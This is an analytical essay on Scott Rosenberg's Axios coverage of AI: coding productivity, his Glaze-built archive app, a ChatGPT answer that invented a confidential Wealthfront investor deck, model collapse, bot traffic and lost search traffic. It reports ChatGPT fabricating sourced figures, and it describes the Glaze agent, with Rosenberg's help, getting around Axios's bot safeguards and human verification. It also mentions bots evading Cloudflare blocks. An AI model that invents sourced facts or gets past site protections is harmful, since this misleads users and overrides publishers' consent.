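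Axios's more durable prediction was that productivity gains would be "elusive", partly because nobody measures programmers' productivity well. Counting lines of code is usually meaningless, since the better program often has fewer of them, and counting features gives a trivial one the same weight as a difficult one. The article mentions Axios itself among the organizations claiming quick wins. Cox had written that his team doubled its output in January and would double it again the next month, but he didn't define output. He also said the company's backlog of technical work was gone, then said a few lines later that it would be gone in months. The 37-minute project is more concrete, although an engineer who has done a similar job before has a head start.

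The Riemann proof illustrates the problem with measuring productivity in lines of code, since its much shorter second version would count as far less output. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the version that Alpöge released ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and a 76,000-line version followed five days later. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that his computer checks confirmed both.

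The article also warned that running swarms of agents was expensive and exhausting, and that the costs would exceed the value unless early adopters could show that the tools were useful to everyone else. Axios reported examples within four months. Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four months and then capped employees' use of AI. One of its executives saw no clear link between the spending and more useful features for customers. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard that ranked employees by AI use, because employees were using AI for throwaway tasks to raise their rank. These cases are better evidence of bad management than of bad software, because they suggest that companies were rewarding AI use for its own sake.

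National figures also support the prediction so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% counting the accompanying boom in share prices. Neither figure measures how much more workers get done with AI. But a gain confined to a few companies would barely show up in national statistics, and Basu observed that most of the economy was still at the starting line. Furman's finding is evidence against claims that the gains would already be large by 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2030.

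Axios was less convincing when it suggested that AI's breakthroughs in software might not carry over to other fields, writing that "Sometimes, what happens in software stays in software." The Riemann proof is a spectacular breakthrough in another field, though mathematics is similar to programming, especially when mathematicians write it in Lean. In both, AI can make thousands of attempts and a computer can easily reject many of the bad ones. Lean provides the check on accuracy that Rosenberg found missing from ChatGPT in 2023. No such check exists for most of what a doctor, a teacher or a lawyer does, and Axios had said in 2024 that errors in those professions could cause havoc. METR's finding suggests that the gains extend to AI research, though METR measured the resulting progress on well-specified tasks. Axios's doubt about other fields therefore still has some force, mainly for work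 that is hard to check.

### An archive of 600 articles

Rosenberg tested AI himself on a deliberately modest task, saving a copy of everything he had written for Axios to his own computer. His Axios author page displayed his more than 600 articles five at a time, and copying at least 120 batches by hand had always daunted him. In 2023, when people began to claim that AI could write decent code, he asked ChatGPT to do the job, and later tried Claude and other tools, but they all failed.

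Eventually, Rosenberg wrote, code that could crawl the site and collect the articles was clearly within reach, but he would still have had to set up a programming environment, manage the code and debug it. He could have done this with some effort, but the whole point was to avoid effort, so he more or less gave up. Then the technology journalist Casey Newton and others praised Glaze, an AI tool that specializes in making Mac apps. Glaze produced a first version in 20 minutes, but it was useless. Rosenberg described each fault in plain English, for instance that the app had a full list of addresses but no text from the articles, and the agent fixed them one by one. After about an hour of this, he had his archive.

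By Rosenberg's own account, the models could probably write the necessary code before he got any use out of them, but he still needed a product that handled everything around the code. His test therefore measured the product's packaging as well as the models' ability, and a programmer would have reported success earlier. His success is good support for the 2023 article's hope that people would one day program in ordinary language. Rosenberg took it as a sign that abundant software made for a single person's needs is a real possibility, which he found exciting. One success on one kind of computer is weak evidence for something so broad, but he claimed only that it was possible.

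It also shows why productivity is hard to measure. If copying an article by hand takes a minute, Glaze saved him about nine hours, minus the time he had spent on three years of failed attempts. But he had never done the copying and probably never would have. He gained something he wanted and otherwise wouldn't have had. He paid nothing for it, so it would barely show up in national statistics.

The same hour of debugging made Rosenberg uneasy. Axios has safeguards against bots, and he had to help Glaze get around some of them, including by ticking the "human verification" box himself. He pointed out that he was human, but software was downloading the pages. An AI developer would do the same thing to take large amounts of Axios's journalism for training without asking. Rosenberg had worried about this before on behalf of ordinary internet users. In April 2023, Axios (2023) credited him with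 an article about how AI companies had built chatbots on blogs, web pages and Reddit posts that people had written for one another, not for AI.

In 2026 Rosenberg was less sure when scraping becomes wrong. Every web browser is an agent that fetches pages on somebody's behalf, and he couldn't say at what point between one page and 600 a reader turns into a bot. What the person does with the pages afterwards, and whether the publisher agreed to it, probably matter more than speed or quantity. Rosenberg insisted that authors should be able to archive their own work, which is hard to dispute as a matter of fairness, although under American law an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write. Glaze can't distinguish a former editor saving his articles from a company taking them without permission. The technique is old, as he acknowledged, but people no longer need expertise to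 use it. He could share his app with former colleagues who wanted archives of their own, but hadn't yet done so.

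## Chatbot errors, bots and the future of the web

Rosenberg could check whether Glaze had worked by opening his archive and looking for the articles, but people who ask a chatbot for facts often can't check the answers so easily. The AI+ issue that he presented alone on July 3, 2025 led with a chatbot answer that took a reporter some work to disprove.

### The investor deck

The newsletter identifies the reporter only as Ryan, who is probably on Axios's deals team, since the item ends with a plug for its deals coverage. Wealthfront, an online investment company, had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Ryan asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, only for "Wealthfront IPO background". The answer was a fairly thorough briefing with figures for revenue, earnings and customer accounts, some of them supposedly from an internal investor slide deck. Ryan then asked about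 the deck. According to ChatGPT's reply, it was about 35 pages long, Wealthfront's advisers had shown it to a few funds in early May, and an investor had passed it on under a non-disclosure agreement.

Axios exposed the error through ordinary reporting. It couldn't verify that the deck existed, the deck's figures differed significantly from those already published, and sources said that the two banks ChatGPT had named as lead advisers weren't working on the listing. When Ryan then asked how ChatGPT could have received a confidential file, ChatGPT retracted the story, calling it "pure conjecture". The retraction is weaker evidence than the banks and the figures, because the same model generated it in reply to a sceptical question, and chatbots often retract correct answers when challenged. The briefing also contained genuine figures from news reports, which made the invented ones harder to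 spot.

In a February 2024 Axios article under his own byline, Rosenberg had explained why such errors are hard to fix by comparing two failures from the previous week. AT&T's mobile network had gone down because of a configuration error. Google's Gemini had drawn Black people in Nazi uniforms and a woman as pope, after Google tried to counteract bias in its training data. An engineer can find and correct a faulty instruction like AT&T's, but Gemini's pictures come from a huge number of weights that determine how probable each possible output is, and developers can't foresee all the results of adjusting them. Rosenberg thought that developers might eventually make their models more factual, but that using generative AI as the basis for knowledge work might also turn out to be "a very bad idea".

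AI tools may be making things up less often now, but Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warned that the remaining errors sound convincing and that people may stop checking tools that are usually right. Users therefore won't necessarily miss fewer errors when the tools make fewer. For example, if a chatbot gets ten answers in a hundred wrong and its user catches seven, the user misses three. If a better chatbot gets only five wrong but the user has stopped checking, the user misses all five.

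Polished delivery makes people less likely to check what they hear or read, and it depends very little on content. Axios' *Google's AI podcast hosts draw crowds* (2024), which names no writer, is about NotebookLM, a Google research tool that can turn documents into a conversation between two synthetic podcast hosts. Somebody gave it a document that repeated the words "poop" and "fart" a thousand times, and the hosts discussed its possible artistic value for ten minutes and brought up Andy Warhol. Axios expected the public to tire of such imitations, which is plausible for entertainment, but a confident paragraph about a company's revenue can be believable without being novel.

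### From a false answer to a polluted web

One careful reader could deal with a single false answer like the invented deck. A system that produces false answers unpredictably is a bigger problem, because its users don't know which answers to check. False answers pollute the web when people or bots publish them and other people or chatbots use them as sources. Axios withheld the deck's figures and the banks' names because a chatbot searching the web might later have repeated them and linked to a respectable news site as the source.

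Rosenberg had worried about a slower version of this process two years earlier. Axios' *AI could choke on its own exhaust as it fills the web* (2023), which he wrote with Ina Fried, describes "model collapse", the decline in quality when developers train models on other models' output. A model tends to produce probable words more than unusual ones, so a second model trained on its output learns from fewer unusual words than the first did and produces even fewer. Fried and Rosenberg reported expert estimates that AI might generate as much as 90% of the information online within a few years.

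AI writing has not flooded the web on the scale predicted, nor have AI models collapsed from training on it. The marketing agency Graphite analysed 65,000 web addresses posted between 2020 and 2025. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported that AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human ones, then fell back to rough equality. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported that the share had stayed near 50% for more than a year. Graphite counted how many articles were posted, not how many people read them, and AI-detection software makes mistakes. Half of all new articles is still an enormous share for something that barely existed before ChatGPT. Today's models are nonetheless far more capable than those of 2023, so their developers have evidently found enough good data or filtered out enough of the bad.

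Filtering the training data doesn't protect a chatbot that looks things up on the live web. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reported that in simulations by Graphite, models that relied on AI-generated reference pages became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations. Graphite sells advice on how to appear in AI search, and identical recommendations can all be correct. But readers normally take agreement between several pages as a sign of accuracy, which it isn't if all the pages are based on one chatbot's answer.

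### Bots on both sides

By August 2025, Rosenberg expected bots to take over much more than writing. *The web's bot-versus-bot future* has no byline on its page, but Axios credited it to him in its August 22 morning newsletter. He divided the web's history into stages, starting in the early 1990s with a network that connected people to people.

That was the web he had celebrated in *Say Everything*. Its first chapter is about Justin Hall, a student who began putting his life online in 1994, and the book treats blogging as the moment when ordinary people could publish for one another without an editor's permission. Critics often pointed out that most blogs had hardly any readers. Rosenberg answered, roughly, that a blog with a few dozen interested readers succeeds on its own terms, and that it makes no sense to judge it as a failed newspaper.

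Then social feeds and travel apps became intermediaries, and people on the web mostly dealt with software rather than each other. Rosenberg forecast a stage in which an individual's AI agent deals with a company's agent while the people on both sides mostly watch.

His main example is shopping. Today a customer compares prices and decides what to buy. AI lets a seller change prices by the microsecond and set a different one for each customer, based partly on who the customer is. Nobody can keep up with that by hand, so AI companies will offer customers bots to deal with the seller's. Suppose a jacket normally sells for $100, but the seller's bot works out that one customer would pay $120 and charges $118. The customer's bot hides the information that made this possible, and gets the price back to $100. Both sides have now paid for software, and the jacket costs the same as before. The customer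 can't give up the bot without risking the extra $18, and the seller has a reason to keep its own as long as some other customers shop without one.

Rosenberg expected the same contest in job applications, classrooms, dating apps and customer service, with huge numbers of transactions that use money and energy but benefit no one. He thought this could continue even if customers didn't want it, as long as investors were willing to fund loss-making AI companies. His argument works well when two sides are fighting over a fixed sum, as with the jacket, but less well when a bot finds a better jacket from a seller the customer had never heard of, which is a real gain. Competition between sellers for the attention of such bots could also push prices down. Rosenberg also said trading bots might learn to collude, which would end the arms race at other people's expense.

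The example assumes that the customer's bot works for the customer. Rosenberg had questioned that assumption at a conference on bots in June 2016. As he later recalled on his blog, he argued there that people had once imagined software agents serving their users, but the chatbots then appearing mostly served large companies. A shopping agent from a company that also sells advertising would have the same conflict of interest, and its user might never notice.

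One of these arms races had already begun. Since the 1990s, websites have used a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs what they may copy, but programs can ignore it. Axios' *The future is all bot vs. bot* (2024), an unsigned forerunner of Rosenberg's article, describes how Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, introduced a tool that blocks AI scrapers and uses machine learning to recognize disguised ones. A year later Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of getting around such blocks. Perplexity replied that the bots were agents helping individual users, which is roughly how Rosenberg would describe his use of Glaze.

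He also thought American law had barely begun to decide who is to blame when an agent does harm. The company that makes it will blame the user's instructions, and the user will blame the company. A German court has since held Google liable for errors in its AI search summaries. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, defended the ruling on the principle that whoever deploys an AI agent should answer for it. The principle is easy to apply to Google, which both makes and publishes its summaries. But if a shopping agent makes a bad purchase, the principle would seem to make the customer responsible, even though only the agent's maker can inspect how it works.

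### What the bot counts measure

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that Cloudflare found bots made 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026. As recently as March, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had expected bots to pass 50% only at the end of 2027. The French security company Thales thinks they passed it in 2023, and put their share at 53% in 2026. Nobody sees the whole web, and the two companies see different parts of it.

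Requests, the messages that browsers and other programs send to servers to get pages or data, are a poor measure of how much people use the web. A researcher quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* pointed out that a research agent may run about 20 searches for a single query. If the person would otherwise have opened three pages, 20 automated requests have replaced three human ones for the same information. Search engines' indexing programs also add to the bot total, as they did long before ChatGPT. Bots can also be undercounted, because agents that imitate human browsing can evade detection and be counted as people.

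The bots' activities matter more for Rosenberg's forecast than their numbers. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, according to the security company HUMAN. He predicted this kind of activity, but growth that large usually means the starting point was tiny. Programs collecting training data still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. The research firm PitchBook estimated that AI agents were doing only about 1% of the work that people could plausibly hand to them. Its analyst Rudy Yang told Fortune that agents can't fully take part in the online economy until someone solves the problems of payments and liability. Rosenberg was right that bots would outnumber people, but that was a fairly safe prediction when some experts already believed bots made up half of all visitors. His more original claim, that bots would mostly deal with other bots, is still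 largely untested.

Axios' *As click behavior rapidly switches, open internet pays the price* (2026) reported that executives at an Axios event in June 2026 said bots could outnumber people by 1,000 to 1 within five years. One of the speakers was Matthew Prince, CEO of Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, though his previous forecast was too cautious.

### Search traffic and reasons to publish

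Bots that read pages on people's behalf don't look at advertisements or buy subscriptions. Axios' *AI leaves web in the lurch* (2025) argues that this could reduce the supply of new writing. The article has no byline, and Axios credited Rosenberg only as one of the editors of the newsletter version. People filled the web with what they knew because they wanted money, a reputation or support for a cause, and Google sent them readers. Chatbots answer those readers' questions directly. If writers then stop publishing or put their work behind paywalls, AI companies lose the new material their products depend on. Axios doubted that licensing deals, including its own with OpenAI, could replace the lost income, and recalled that Facebook's payments to publishers had been "fickle and fleeting".

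The first half of this argument has held up. Search traffic fell over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones, according to Chartbeat data in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Google's search traffic to publishers fell by 34% in one year, according to a later Axios report cited in Slashdot's *Publishers Are Losing Google Traffic As AI Answers Replace Links*. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, and Google disputed the connection in 2025, but it is hard to think of another cause this large.

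There is much less evidence that people are publishing less as a result. The bloggers in *Say Everything* give some reason to doubt it, since many of them started before blogging made any money. Lost advertising should therefore close newsrooms before it stops hobbyists from writing. But hobbyists want readers, and they lose readers too when a chatbot uses their posts without sending anyone to their blogs.

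Some publishers are adapting to the bots. Rosenberg cited the rise of "generative engine optimization", or writing pages so that chatbots will use them in their answers, as one sign that bots had taken over. *The digital world disruption* (July 2026), from his former employer Axios, argued that publishers would have to format their work for both people and AI. It added that Smart Brevity "works wonders with AI" and that Axios was helping other companies get similar results.

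The second part of Rosenberg's series, published three days after the first, is about people who would rather resist. Axios' *Revenge of the meat bags* (2025) has no byline either, and Axios named Rosenberg only as an editor of the newsletter that carried it, though he may well have written both parts. It lists five responses: slowing AI development, slowing down one's own life, choosing media made by people, being "spiky" or unpredictable enough that no model would have produced the same idea, and staying offline. The article acknowledges a flaw in spikiness, which is that anything original someone posts becomes training data that models can then imitate. The novelist Robin Sloan avoids this by printing some of his thoughts on paper and keeping them off the web. That protects his ideas from AI companies, but it also keeps them from strangers who might have found them through a link. In *Say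 Everything*, reaching those strangers was much of the point of the web.

Courts may decide how much choice writers have. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its journalism, and in early September 2026 each of the three asked the judge to rule in its favour before a possible trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Rosenberg hasn't proposed a rule. In his July post about Glaze, he wrote that copyright, payment and authorship would have to change, and that for every hour the new apps save, people will need many more to work this out. A victory for the Times could force AI companies to pay for training data, but it might do little for search traffic. Copyright protects an article's wording and not its facts, so a chatbot can still use those facts to answer readers' questions without sending them to the newspaper.
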